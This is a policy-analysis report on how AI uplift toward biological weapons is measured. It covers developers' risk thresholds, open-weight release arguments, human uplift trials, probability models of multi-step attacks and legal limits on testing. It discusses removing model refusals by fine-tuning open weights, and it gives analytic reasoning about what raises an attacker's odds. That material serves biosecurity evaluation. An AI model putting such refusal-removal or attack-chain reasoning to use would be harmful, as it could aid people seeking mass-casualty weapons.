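A convincing limit would also need an estimate of how many people might attempt an attack and how likely they are to succeed without AI. Anthropic says it isn't sure how trial results translate into real uplift, and that it uses a probabilistic model to make the estimate. The card gives none of the model's assumptions, so readers can't check why Anthropic set the limit at 2.8 rather than 2 or 4.

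Anthropic withholds some thresholds and results because they are sensitive. This is a legitimate reason to keep parts of a rubric private, since a list of the key steps and common fatal mistakes could help an attacker. Ho and Berg accept this but doubt that it explains all the omissions. For example, it would hardly help anyone build a weapon to know the range of possible scores, what a "±" sign means, or whether graders knew which plans came from people with access to Claude.

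Some outsiders see more than the public does. Anthropic gave the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute access to Claude Opus 4.5 before launch, and promised both a minimally redacted report on the model's capabilities. The two government bodies can therefore challenge the company's conclusions, although readers of the system card can't tell whether they agreed. Deloitte also provides an outside check, but a limited one, because any blind spot it had could affect several tests. For Claude Opus 4, it graded the planning trial, wrote the weapons questions and supplied the specialists who questioned the model.

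Developers also have a motive to find less risk than there is, because safeguards cost money and frustrate customers. For this reason, Ho and Berg would trust tests by independent organisations more. The decision on Claude Opus 4 went against that motive, which counts in Anthropic's favour. The findings that later models fall short of ASL-4 or CB-2 deserve closer scrutiny, because in those cases Anthropic reached the conclusion that was cheaper for it.

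Thresholds can also change as models approach them. Obsolete's *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* points out that Anthropic promised in 2023 to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4, its policy still had no public definition of ASL-4, although the company said it had ruled out the need for ASL-4. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. The Opus 4 card describes the kind of threat ASL-4 was meant to cover but calls the work preliminary. Revising a policy as knowledge improves is reasonable, and nobody in 2023 could have written good thresholds for the models of 2026, but it means that a commitment made years ahead constrains the company less than it appears to.

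Despite these faults, Ho and Berg thought Anthropic was largely justified in taking the ASL-3 precautions, because the evidence was too weak either to show that language models let amateurs build biological weapons or to rule it out. This argument is persuasive for protections that a company can add quickly and later remove. It is much less useful for deciding when to withhold a model altogether or when it would be safe to relax precautions.

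### A proposal to fix the criteria in advance

Gupta and colleagues, from Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights, proposed the threshold exceedance framework in July 2026 to remove some of this discretion. The framework requires researchers to specify, before collecting data, who counts as a non-expert, which parts of an attack the plans must cover and how large a gain is material.

For biology, participants must have passed at least one relevant college course but not completed a degree in the subject. A gain is material only if it is statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons and is at least 10% of the scale. It must meet both conditions on the same measure when people write new plans with the model and again when they use it to revise old ones. Further criteria cover whether the model gives expert-level instruction and how likely the plans are to succeed, judged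 against the record of real attacks.

Gupta and colleagues applied the framework to an unreleased model with 527 participants across the four kinds of weapon. The biological part had 139 people, several times as many as Anthropic's planning trial. The model did not provide material uplift in biology. Experts rated its instruction as expert-level or better in 19% of the cases they assessed, and the lowest of the graders' average estimates was a 7% chance that the biological plans would deliver a weapon. Only the radiological plans showed material uplift.

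This doesn't contradict Anthropic's result, because the model, participants, scenarios, grading and standard were all different. Both standards are defensible, but they would have supported different conclusions from the same scores. Claude Opus 4's gain of 38 points would have been nearly four times the minimum in the framework's size test, whereas Anthropic's ratio placed it just inside the acceptable range. The framework could not have been applied in full, though, because Anthropic did not test whether the model helped people to revise plans.

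Fixing a rule in advance stops a company from choosing a convenient one later, but it doesn't show that the rule is right. Gupta and colleagues settled some of their cut-offs in discussion with experts, and they don't derive the 10% minimum from an estimate of harm. Their rule is also demanding, because a model that greatly improved new plans but did little for existing ones would not meet it. The rule uses the same correction for multiple comparisons as OpenAI's GPT-4 trial, with the same risk of missing a real danger.

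The framework's best feature may be the retest after mitigation. After the radiological result, the developers trained the model against the kinds of help that had caused the gain, updated the filters and ran the test again, and the model no longer exceeded the limits. Anthropic runs its trials without safeguards to find out what a model could do for an attacker who got past them. Repeating a trial with the safeguards on would also measure how much they reduce the 38-point gain.

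## Open-weight models measured against what is already public

A company that hosts a model on its own servers can block users and tighten its filters after a bad test result. It loses both options when it releases an open-weight model, because anyone can download the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and run their own copy. Users can also train their copies to stop refusing harmful requests, and the company cannot recall those copies. Technical safeguards for open models will withstand only some degree of tampering, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026). A trial of the model as released therefore can't show how much it would help someone who has removed its safeguards.

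Despite these reasons for caution, withholding a new model may protect nobody if an attacker can already download a similar one. Developers of open-weight models therefore often ask about marginal risk, which is the risk a release would add to that from what is already public.

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed a method for assessing how much risk open models add beyond that of existing technology. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists the method's six steps: specify the threat, assess the existing risk without open models, assess the existing defences, show how much risk the open weights add, assess how hard it would be to defend against the added risk, and state the assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues reviewed research on misuse, including bioweapons, and found too little evidence to say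 how much risk open models added beyond that of older technology.

Earlier comparisons used a world without open models as the baseline. Developers have since tended to compare a new release with other open models, and that standard gets easier to meet as more of them come out.

### OpenAI's worst-case test, 2025

Before releasing its gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI asked two questions, which it describes in the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). The first was whether an attacker could adapt the larger model to reach OpenAI's High capability level. The second was whether releasing that model would significantly advance what open models could do in biology.

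For *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI adapted the model to be as capable as possible in biology and to stop refusing requests. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget of a million dollars or more, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They compared the adapted model with three open models (DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3) and with a non-refusing version of OpenAI's closed model o3. The models answered questions on their own, so the study measured capability rather than uplift.

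The adapted model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four internal biology tests and did worse on the other three. On SecureBio's four tests it did about as well as o3 on average, and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1. It was generally the most capable of the open models, though its lead was often within the margin of error. It did worse than human experts at correcting written laboratory procedures.

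OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below High, and its Safety Advisory Group concluded that the adapted gpt-oss was also below High. OpenAI found that another open model already scored about as well as the unadapted gpt-oss on most tests. These results contributed to its decision to release the weights.

The comparison with other open models probably overstates how much gpt-oss added, because OpenAI adapted its own model but not the others. That strengthens the case for release. The comparison with o3 is less relevant to marginal risk, since it used a version that never refused, which attackers couldn't access. Wallace and colleagues treated that version as an upper limit on what someone might get by tricking the public one. But OpenAI can monitor and ban people who try to trick o3, which it can't do to someone running gpt-oss at home. Wallace and colleagues also accept that a better-equipped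 attacker might get more out of gpt-oss than they did.

### The Beam trial, 2026

The startup Reflection AI announced its first open-weight model, Beam, in October 2026. The company's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) rates Beam's biological risk as "Limited", meaning that Beam does not materially expand the threat relative to comparable open models. Broadband Breakfast's *Rachel Appleton Brings Experience in AI Transparency to an Open-Model Developer* (2026) points out that this is not a finding that the model poses no danger.

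The scores from SecureBio's question sets show the difference. Reflection AI compared Beam with 12 other open models:

| Test | Beam | Best of the other open models | Expert reference score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 48.5% | 59.3% | 33% |
| World-Class Bio | 37.9% | 47.9% | 14% |
| Virology Capabilities Test, text-only questions | 52.0% | 56.4% | 21.1% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 61.0% | 60.7% | 31% |

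Beam scored well above the expert reference on every test, which is not reassuring in itself. But on each test at least one open model did better or came within a point of it, so the scores support the claim that Beam adds little to what is already public.

Reflection also ran a small trial with people. Twenty participants without a science or engineering background, educated to undergraduate level at most, had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus in a laboratory. Scientists had already reconstructed this virus and published their work. Ten participants used a pre-launch version of Beam, and the other ten used Kimi K3, a leading open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They could use no other resources, and Reflection hid the models' names from them.

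Nemesys Insights, the firm that helped develop the threshold exceedance framework, wrote a 14-item rubric. The items made up 80% of the score, and the rest depended on how far the plan got through the stages of the work. One specialist graded the plans.

The Kimi K3 group's average score was 6.6, and the Beam group's was 0.4. The median was zero in both groups, because eight people with Kimi K3 and nine with Beam scored nothing. One person with Kimi K3 scored 56, about 85% of that group's total.

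The result depends almost entirely on that person. If they had swapped places with a Beam user who scored zero, and each had kept the same score, Beam would have averaged about 6 and Kimi K3 about 1. Even if the two models were equally helpful, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed about half the time.

Reflection AI acknowledges most of these limits. The trial was small, covered one pathogen, involved no wet-lab work and found no statistically significant difference. The company treats it as one piece of evidence among several. Yet it concludes that "neither model offers material bio uplift to novice threat actors", which the trial can't show. The trial had no internet-only group, unlike Anthropic's planning trials, so it didn't measure uplift over the internet. The score of 56 would also be worrying if other novices could repeat it. Nobody with Beam scored close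 to that, but ten people are too few to rule it out.

The task was too hard to separate the models, since 17 of the 20 people scored zero. Refusals may also explain some of Beam's lower average. On a SecureBio test of high-risk biology requests, Beam refused 64.6%, while Kimi K3 refused no more than 35.9%. Anyone who downloads Beam can try to remove its refusals, so any safety advantage over Kimi K3 might disappear soon after release. Unlike OpenAI's, the biological evidence that Reflection cites for its rating doesn't include tests of a version that the company's own staff adapted as an attacker would.

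Reflection planned to publish its safety results alongside the weights, according to Help Net Security's *Reflection's Beam trails top open models on coding tests* (2026). *Reflection AI open-sources Beam's weights, post-training recipes* (Deutscher, 2026) reported the release of the weights on 16 October, but Broadband Breakfast dates the safety report to 5 November. Unless an earlier version came out, people could download Beam for almost three weeks before outsiders could check the case for releasing it.

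### How small steps add up

Suppose 5% of novices can complete a harmless proxy task using only the internet. Five developers then release open models one after another. Each developer compares its model with the best one already public and treats a gain of less than 5 percentage points as negligible.

| Available to novices | Success rate | Gain over previous release | Gain over internet |
|---|---|---|---|
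| Internet only | 5% | | |
| Model 1 | 9% | 4 points | 4 points |
| Model 2 | 13% | 4 points | 8 points |
| Model 3 | 17% | 4 points | 12 points |
| Model 4 | 21% | 4 points | 16 points |
| Model 5 | 25% | 4 points | 20 points |

Every model passes its developer's test, but novices end up five times as likely to succeed. Trials that compare each model with the one before it would usually miss this increase. With 100 people per group, a trial would detect the difference between models 4 and 5 only about 10% of the time, but it would almost always detect the total gain over using the internet alone.

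Real releases partly follow this pattern. The adapted gpt-oss scored 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1 on SecureBio's tests, and OpenAI considered the added risk small. By late 2026, gpt-oss and Inkling were both among the 12 models in Beam's baseline. Thinking Machines had released Inkling after concluding that it was unlikely to add material risk beyond existing open models, as the company explains in *A Safe Path to Open Weights*. Inkling was one of only two models to outscore Beam on the virology questions. Beam doesn't look like a further step up, but its scores would have been much harder to call immaterial if nobody had released those models first.

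A promise not to extend the frontier does not stop open models from becoming more capable. In October 2026, Moonshot said it aimed not to release open weights that would extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Its new Kimi K3.1 Pro nevertheless outperformed its predecessor on the company's own cyber test, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* puts closed models 6 to 12 months ahead of open ones. If the frontier includes closed models, open models can keep improving under such a promise for as long as the closed ones do.

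Even so, marginal comparison makes sense for a decision about a single release. Withholding Beam would have left Kimi K3 available and given up some of the benefits that Kapoor and colleagues attribute to open models, such as more competition, more transparency and less concentrated decision-making. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) likewise treats the added risk as minimal when a model only replicates capabilities that are already cheap and accessible. Once one careless developer has exceeded a fixed limit on capability, the limit stops careful developers from releasing equivalent models and makes hardly anyone safer.

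This argument works only if the models are equivalent, which similar test scores don't establish. Wallace and colleagues point out that models may also differ in how easy they are to adapt or run and how often they make things up. Thinking Machines considered whether Inkling's ability to handle images and audio, or its accessibility, would make harmful capabilities easier to use. It calls a finding that a model does not advance the frontier "important but not sufficient". Reflection roughly estimates that Beam needs a quarter to a third as much computing as many comparable models. If so, Beam could make the same abilities available to more people even if its test scores were no higher.

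Marginal comparison also lets the least cautious developer set the standard. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) argues for basing release decisions on demonstrated safety and the risk in context, instead of ideology or precedent. A developer that justifies a release mainly by pointing to a rival's is relying on precedent, however carefully it has compared the two models. Wallace and colleagues, who relied partly on a marginal comparison themselves, urge developers to consider absolute risk as well. They warn that a series of releases could bring open models to dangerous levels even if no single release is a clear jump from the one before.

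Developers could report both the gain over existing open models and the total gain over a fixed baseline like Anthropic's. The first helps a company decide whether its own release would change anything, and a government needs the second to plan its defences. Reflection could have added a third group with only the internet, although a group of ten people could have detected only a very large gain.

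Thinking Machines also suggests releasing models in stages, from limited hosted access to monitored public use and then, if the evidence supports it, open weights. This lets a developer withdraw access if it finds a problem before it releases the weights. But a competitor can publish similar weights in the meantime, raising the baseline and making the remaining stages look pointless.

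## How uplift differs by stage, user and kind of task

Trials of AI and biology have produced different results partly because they tested different people on different tasks. The table lists the main trials that had a comparison group, from written work to laboratory work. Most dealt with known threats, but in *Foundation models may exhibit staged progression in novel CBRN threat disclosure*, Esvelt (2025) asked biologists about a threat that was not yet public.

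| Study | Users | Baseline | Task | Models from | Result with AI against baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Novices | Internet | Biology questions and programming | Mid-2025 | About 17% correct against 5% |
| Esvelt | Trained biologists | Internet | Assessing a novel threat | Late 2024 | 28.5 out of 100 against 43.5 (not significant) |
| RAND | Mixed teams | Internet | Attack plan | 2023 | 3.30 out of 9 against 3.52 (not significant) |
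| OpenAI | Experts | Internet | Written answers on five stages | 2023 | 0.88 points higher out of 10 (significance disputed) |
| OpenAI | Students | Internet | Written answers on five stages | 2023 | 0.25 points higher out of 10 (not significant) |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | Novices | Internet | Plan for acquiring a weapon | May 2025 | 63% against 25% |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.5 | Experts | Internet | Procedure for reconstructing a virus | Late 2025 | 0.67 against about 0.34 |
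| Anthropic, Claude Mythos Preview | Experts | Internet | Procedure for reconstructing a virus | 2026 | 0.64 against 0.37 |
| Gupta and colleagues | People with some biology coursework | Internet | Attack plan | Unnamed model, reported in 2026 | No material uplift |
| Reflection AI | Novices | Kimi K3 | Plan for reconstructing a virus | 2026 | 0.4 points against 6.6 (not significant) |
| Los Alamos | Beginners | Internet | Three days of laboratory work | Late 2024 | 4 of 5 finished against 3 of 5 |
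| Active Site | Beginners | Internet | Eight weeks of laboratory work | Mid-2025 | 5.2% finished against 6.6% (not significant) |

Ranking these results by size would be misleading because they use different scales and several depend on a handful of people. Comparing trials that differ in only one or two ways is more useful.

### Planning against hands-on work

The trials by Zhang and colleagues and by Active Site offer the best comparison between computer-based and laboratory tasks. Both gave beginners much the same models from mid-2025, and both used the internet as the baseline. On the computer-based tasks, beginners with AI were about 3.5 times as likely to be right, with an interval of roughly 2.4 to 5.3. On the core laboratory tasks, they were 0.79 times as likely to succeed, with an interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The intervals barely overlap, which is fairly good evidence that the models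 increased success by a larger factor on computer-based tasks than on laboratory tasks, though they may still have helped in the laboratory.

AI does not always help most with planning, however. Gupta and colleagues tested plans for four kinds of weapon and found the least uplift in biology. Their participants had to plan a whole attack by one person with $7,500, from getting materials to avoiding capture. Novices in Anthropic's trial planned only how to acquire a weapon and gained 38 percentage points. A narrow plan may be easier to improve with a chatbot than a complete one, but the two trials also used different models and grading rules.

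Gupta and colleagues graded the science in each plan separately from the practical side, such as avoiding the police. They found that a model could improve one without the other, a difference that a single score for "planning" would hide. In the chemical plans, the model had no measurable effect on the science, but when people revised an existing plan, its help with the practical side came close to the study's limit.

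In the laboratory, AI seemed to help most with keeping cells alive, which takes manual skill, and not at all with joining DNA, which began with choosing the pieces on a computer. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* explains that participants easily got step-by-step instructions for cell culture, while the DNA task required the models to analyse sequences, which they often got wrong. AI may therefore help with a hands-on task if ordinary instructions are enough, but not with a computer-based one if the model makes mistakes that a beginner can't see.

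### Why a threefold gain can still end in failure

An attack requires several steps to succeed in sequence. Olvera points out in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard* that seven steps with a 50% chance each give less than a 1% chance overall (0.5⁷, or about 0.8%). The other rows show how the overall chance changes if someone gets help with some of the steps. All the numbers are invented.

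| Chances at the seven steps | Chance that all seven succeed |
|---|---|
| All at 50% | 0.8% |
| Three at 75%, four at 50% | 2.6% |
| Three at 100%, four at 50% | 6.3% |
| Six at 100%, one at 5% | 5% |

Raising the chance of success at three steps to 75% more than triples the overall chance, but the attacker still fails 97 times in 100. Even if AI made those three steps certain to work, the attacker would fail 94 times in 100. In the last row, six steps are certain to work, but the overall chance is only 5% because that is the chance of success at the one step AI didn't improve.

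Olvera concludes that an unskilled attacker's odds of success would stay extremely low even if a language model helped with some steps. That is a fair conclusion about a single attempt, but it is less reassuring for a government, which has to consider everyone who might try. If 100 groups tried, the model's help would raise the expected number of successes from 0.8 to 2.6.

If AI triples the chance of success at one step and changes nothing else, it triples the overall chance, however hard the other steps are. But the overall gain in percentage points is smaller. If the remaining steps together have a 1% chance of success, a 40-point rise at one step, from 20% to 60%, raises the overall chance by only 0.4 points, from 0.2% to 0.6%. A trial of a single stage can therefore find a very large effect that adds little to the chance of a complete attack.

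### Retries, teams and hired help

This model assumes that one person tries each step once and that success at one step is independent of success at the next. Neither assumption holds in real projects, and the differences mostly help the attacker.

Retries make the largest difference. If each step can be retried once, the chance of passing a 50% step rises to 75%, and the chance of completing all seven rises from 0.8% to 13%. Someone who could attempt the 5% step 20 times would have about a 64% chance of passing it. These figures assume that attempts are independent, which is often false, because a person who misunderstands a method will probably repeat the mistake. Attempts also use materials and time, and Olvera notes that someone who skips a check may not discover a failure until three steps later. Active Site allowed unlimited attempts within its eight weeks, and very few people finished.

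A team can give each step to whoever is best at it. If two people each have an independent 50% chance of completing a step, the chance that at least one succeeds is 75%, the same as for one person who gets two tries. But larger groups are harder to manage and to keep secret, as Aum Shinrikyo and the state programmes found.

People who are good at one step also tend to be good at others. Suppose that one person in ten has a 90% chance at every step and the other nine have about 46%, which keeps the average at 50%. The average chance of completing all seven steps is then 5.1%, compared with 0.8% if everyone had a 50% chance at each step, and the most skilled tenth account for more than 90% of the successes.

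Active Site's results weakly suggest that people who succeeded at one task were more likely to succeed at another. Of 153 people, 26 joined the DNA correctly and about 23 produced the virus. Nine did both, compared with the four or so expected if the two successes were unrelated. The numbers are small, and some of the difference comes from people who left early and so failed everything. Still, multiplying the two tasks' success rates would have underestimated how many people could do both.

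Attackers could also pay or persuade someone else to do a step. Their own skill at that step would then matter less than whether the other person agreed to do it and whether they asked questions. None of the trials in the table measured this.

### Speed against success

AI could make someone faster without making them more likely to succeed in the end. In Active Site's trial, people with AI succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner, but their speed did not differ significantly on the other tasks or on the core sequence. OpenAI's trial found no time savings on tasks that took about half an hour.

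If AI speeds up the work, someone with a deadline can make more attempts. Suppose a step works 5% of the time and each attempt takes four weeks. In 24 weeks a person can make six attempts, which gives a 26% chance of success. If AI cuts each attempt to three weeks, they can make eight, and the chance rises to 34%, even though each attempt is no more likely to work. Someone without a deadline would gain less. Working faster might also leave the authorities less time to notice, but no trial has measured that.

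There is some evidence that AI can make work more frustrating, which might lead people to give up. Zhang and colleagues estimated that access to AI increased the share of written responses showing frustration by 39 percentage points. In Active Site's trial, however, the two groups reported similar frustration on a standard questionnaire throughout the eight weeks. The questionnaire is probably the better measure, because Zhang and colleagues used language models to judge what participants wrote. Neither trial included people with an attacker's motives.

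### Does expert uplift matter more than novice uplift?

Some people in biosecurity argue that trials with novices measure the wrong thing. Experts can judge a model's answers and may already have a laboratory, so they should be able to use a better model before novices can. If so, a test that shows danger only once novices succeed would show it too late. The anthrax letters of 2001 give this argument some support, since investigators concluded that a trained researcher sent them.

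The usual reply is that there are far more novices. Whether that settles the matter depends on how much AI adds to each person's chance. Suppose that a novice has a 50% chance at each of seven steps, an expert has 90%, and AI halves the chance of failure at three of the steps for both:

| | Without AI | With AI | Ratio | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 0.8% | 2.6% | 3.4 | 1.9 points |
| Expert | 47.8% | 56.3% | 1.2 | 8.4 points |

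The novice has the larger ratio, but the expert gains more percentage points. The number of successful attacks AI adds depends on the gain in points, so on these numbers AI adds more through novices than through experts if at least five times as many novices try.

The novice's 50% chance is generous, though. If the novice has only a 5% chance of completing one of the steps that AI doesn't help with, there would have to be about 45 times as many novices as experts. With two such steps, there would have to be about 450 times as many.

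The real imbalance could be larger than that. Peppin and colleagues cite an estimate that about 30,000 people have the necessary skills and access. The world has several billion adults, but most of them could not spend months and thousands of dollars on a secret project, and nobody knows how willingness to try differs between experts and novices. The argument from numbers is strong if novices have a small but real chance of success, but it fails if some steps are close to impossible for them.

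The trials don't show that experts gain more from AI than novices. In Anthropic's trials of Claude Opus 4, novices gained 38 points on their plans, while doctoral-level biologists gained about 22 on a laboratory procedure, though the different tasks and rubrics make this a loose comparison. In OpenAI's trial, experts gained more than students, but the experts used a version of GPT-4 that refused less often. Active Site found that prior biology experience made no significant difference to AI's effect on cell culture (P = 0.27). This is weak evidence about experts, because 84% of participants scored 10 or less on a 30-point scale of experience.

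In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, novices with AI beat experts, but some of their lead may come from having more time. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while novices had up to an hour and a half on most of the same tests.

The strongest reasons to measure experts are that doing so can give early warning and that novices have almost no chance of carrying out the most harmful kinds of attack. The case is weaker when the concern is the total number of attacks. Dividing people into novices and experts also leaves out those with a few years of relevant training, who may lack only one or two skills. Gupta and colleagues deliberately excluded this group, along with people who had no training.

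No public wet-lab trial seems to have measured uplift for experts. Experts vary so much that a trial with random assignment would need many of them. Researchers could instead have each expert do two matched tasks, one with AI and one without, and compare the two results. Half the experts should start with AI, so that practice doesn't favour one condition. The researchers would still have to find pairs of tasks that are equally hard for people with different specialties.

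### Known and novel threats

A model can help with a known threat by explaining published work. Its help with novel threats is harder to study, because testers need a threat that they understand but that is absent from the model's training data.

Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, helped write a report about a hypothetical organism that could be catastrophic if anyone created it. In late 2024, before the report came out, he gave 12 people with graduate training in biology one hour to predict what would happen if someone released the organism. Ten could use Claude Sonnet 3.5 and web search, and two could use only web search.

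The group with Claude averaged 28.5 out of 100, and the two people without it averaged 43.5. A magazine article from 2010 scored 36 on the same rubric. Claude often made a wrong claim early, and the participants mostly accepted it. When Esvelt questioned the same model, trying not to reveal anything, its summary scored 80. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 3.5, scored 5 when he questioned it.

He suggests that models pass through four stages:

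| Stage | Who could learn of a novel threat from the model |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nobody |
| 2 | An expert who already knows of the threat |
| 3 | An expert who doesn't |
| 4 | Someone without training |

Esvelt placed Haiku at the first stage and Sonnet at the second. A user learns nothing new from a model at the second stage, but Esvelt argues that developers could take reaching it as a warning to add safeguards before the third. He also cautions that a new model might skip a stage.

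The experiment is too small to show whether Claude helped or hurt, since only two people worked without it. The gap between Esvelt's score and the participants' is more striking, but he may have unintentionally given hints. Claude Sonnet 3.5 also helped mark the answers, including its own. The result is best taken as one example of how much a model's usefulness can depend on what the user already knows.

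Olvera expects AI to help less with novel biology because fewer people have done such work and less of it is published. She also cites the microbiologist Michael Montague, who considers designing a virus harder than rocketry. When a rocket fails, engineers can usually find the part that broke, but a failed biological design may not show whether the designer was close. A better chatbot can improve the designer's guesses, but the missing data has to come from experiments.

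### Biological design tools

Specialised design tools might help more than chatbots do with novel work. A chatbot learns mainly from text and can explain a method to someone who doesn't understand it. A biological design tool learns from data such as protein or DNA sequences, and produces new sequences or predicts how a sequence will behave. Its user has to specify the problem, judge the output and test it in a laboratory, so these tools are most useful to people who already have those skills. The main worry is that they could make the worst possible attack worse, rather than let more people carry out a known one.

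That distinction is weakening because language models can now operate some of the tools. *Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)* (2026) tests how well the models use protein design software. It does not measure uplift, but it proposes trials that would compare novices, trained researchers without computing experience, and specialists who have never used such tools. Until someone runs those trials, nobody knows how much of the expertise these systems replace.

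In *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026), AI agents beat the median human expert at designing DNA fragments and at writing code for laboratory robots. The agents did well on tasks that drew on published methods and less well on one that required new reasoning. This fits Olvera's view that AI is weaker where it has less earlier work to learn from, although the benchmark contains only three tasks.

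*BioTIER* (2026) describes an index from RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience that rates biological AI tools on their capabilities, potential for misuse, accessibility and maturity. The ratings can help governments and developers decide which tools deserve attention first, but they do not measure uplift.

### Safeguards on and off

The trials in the table also differ in whether the model's safeguards were on. RAND's chatbots had them on, while Anthropic and Active Site used models with some or all of them off. Comparing these trials does not show how much safeguards reduce uplift, because the models, people and tasks also differed. A better test would randomly assign people to use a model with its safeguards, the same model without them, or only the internet, roughly as OpenAI did for GPT-4o.

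Mahato (2026), in *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift*, uses "uplift" differently, to mean the change in a system's benchmark results when safeguards are added or altered. The study has no human participants. He separates two sources of protection, the model provider's refusals and any filter that someone else adds afterwards.

In his main experiment, two of six combinations of model and added filter met his standard, and both used Claude Opus 4.5. They blocked risky questions more often than matched harmless ones, by 51 and 55 percentage points. But Claude's own refusals already produced a 55-point gap without either filter. One filter changed nothing, and the other narrowed the gap by about 4 points because it blocked more of the harmless questions. Someone who looked only at the final results would have credited the filters with a gap that came from the provider's model.

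On a new set of 104 matched pairs, Claude refused 92 of the questions it was supposed to refuse, but also 31 (30%) of the harmless ones. Mahato had set a limit of 20% for refusals of harmless questions, and both combinations exceeded it.

He then tested whether language models could judge how much useful information remained in an edited answer. They identified the direction of the change only 36% to 59% of the time, far below the 90% he required. He therefore does not claim that the safeguards reduced biological risk. He is right not to, because only a trial with people can show whether users could have answered the blocked questions with a search engine, and whether the answers they did receive were of any use to them.

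### Stages that no public trial has tested

The largest gaps in the evidence are on obtaining materials and releasing a weapon, because study participants have only written about these stages. In the study by Gupta and colleagues, experts read the biological plans and estimated the chance that the plans would cause mass casualties. Their lowest average estimate was 2.6%, but nobody can check that figure against results.

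Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials, and its participants never had to use the product of one task in the next. This arrangement avoids problems that Olvera describes. Biological materials spoil, equipment drifts out of calibration or breaks, and a secret laboratory might expose itself by calling a technician. Any of these problems could be the 5% step that limits the whole chain, and a chatbot might help with some of them, for instance by diagnosing a faulty machine.

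The US rules of November 2026 on ordering synthetic DNA concern the first of these gaps. The trials in the table can't show how such rules affect uplift, because participants either only wrote about getting materials or used materials the researchers supplied. If the rules make it much harder for someone without a legitimate purpose to get DNA, they could limit the overall chance of success even as chatbots improve.

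Automated laboratories could have the opposite effect, turning some hands-on work into computer-based work. Chan and colleagues cite demonstrations in which systems based on language models planned and carried out physical experiments on their own. The robot-programming results in *ABC-Bench* suggest that a user might not need to write the code for the robots either. A novice with access to such a laboratory could then benefit from AI on tasks that now take beginners months of practice. Active Site's results would therefore poorly predict what that person could do.

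Access to the laboratory would become the main obstacle, and its owner could check who the customers are and what they ask for. Automation also wouldn't fix planning mistakes. Many Active Site participants made faulty DNA plans, and a robot following those plans would have failed too.

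## Ethical and legal limits on testing

No researcher may run a complete test of whether AI helps people carry out a biological attack. The test would require one group with AI and another without it to obtain, produce, prepare and release a dangerous agent. Releasing the agent could kill people, and making it as a weapon is a serious crime even if nobody releases it. Every trial therefore stops short of the real task. The law sets some of the limits, and researchers and their ethics boards have to set the rest.

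### What the law forbids and allows

The main treaty is the Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and came into force in 1975. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had banned only the use of biological weapons. According to the UN disarmament office's (UNODA) page *Biological Weapons Convention*, countries that join promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire biological agents or toxins in types and quantities they cannot justify by "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". They also give up equipment designed to deliver such agents for hostile purposes.

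Whether work is legal under the Biological Weapons Convention depends on its purpose, so the treaty needs no list of banned germs. A laboratory may grow a dangerous virus to develop a vaccine, but a government that grew the same virus for a weapon would break the treaty. Outsiders often can't tell which purpose the work serves, and the Convention has no inspectors.

In 1999 and 2000, a Pentagon agency had a small team build a germ production plant from commercially available equipment, to see whether terrorists could do the same undetected. The team made only a harmless relative of the anthrax bacterium, but the project, called Bacchus, was still closer to a realistic test than any public AI trial. When the New York Times revealed it in 2001, arms-control experts disagreed about whether Bacchus and related secret work complied with the Biological Weapons Convention.

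The Convention binds governments, which need their own criminal laws to punish individuals. In the United States, the U.S. Code's *Prohibitions with respect to biological weapons* (2013) sets a maximum sentence of life in prison for knowingly developing, acquiring or possessing a biological agent for use as a weapon. The same maximum applies to attempting or conspiring to do this, and to knowingly helping a foreign state or an organisation to do it. A separate offence, with a maximum of ten years, covers possessing an agent of a type or in a quantity that a protective, research or other peaceful purpose doesn't reasonably justify, even if the agent isn't meant for use as a weapon. Possessing certain listed agents without registration is also a crime.

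Suppose researchers wanted beginners to grow a pandemic virus, with and without a chatbot. They could claim a protective purpose, since the result would help governments prepare, but they would probably struggle to justify using that virus when a harmless one would test many of the same skills.

Questioning a chatbot is much less likely to break these laws, because the offences concern agents, toxins and delivery systems, and a tester who wants to improve a model's safeguards does not intend to make a weapon. The rules on sharing information raise harder legal questions for AI testers.

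### When showing someone a transcript is an export

Under US law, giving controlled information to a foreign national counts as an export to that person's country, even if both people are in the same American office. *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) explains how this affects AI companies. The Commerce Department controls dual-use information, such as unpublished methods for producing certain pathogens. The State Department has stricter controls on military information, including information about agents modified for use as weapons. A chatbot's answer during a test could fall under either set of rules.

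A company might need a licence to show a model's answer to a British or Canadian specialist. Licences can take a month or more, while companies often want to finish testing within weeks. A company can delay the release, risk heavy penalties by testing without a licence, or use only American testers, which would exclude many of the leading experts in biosecurity.

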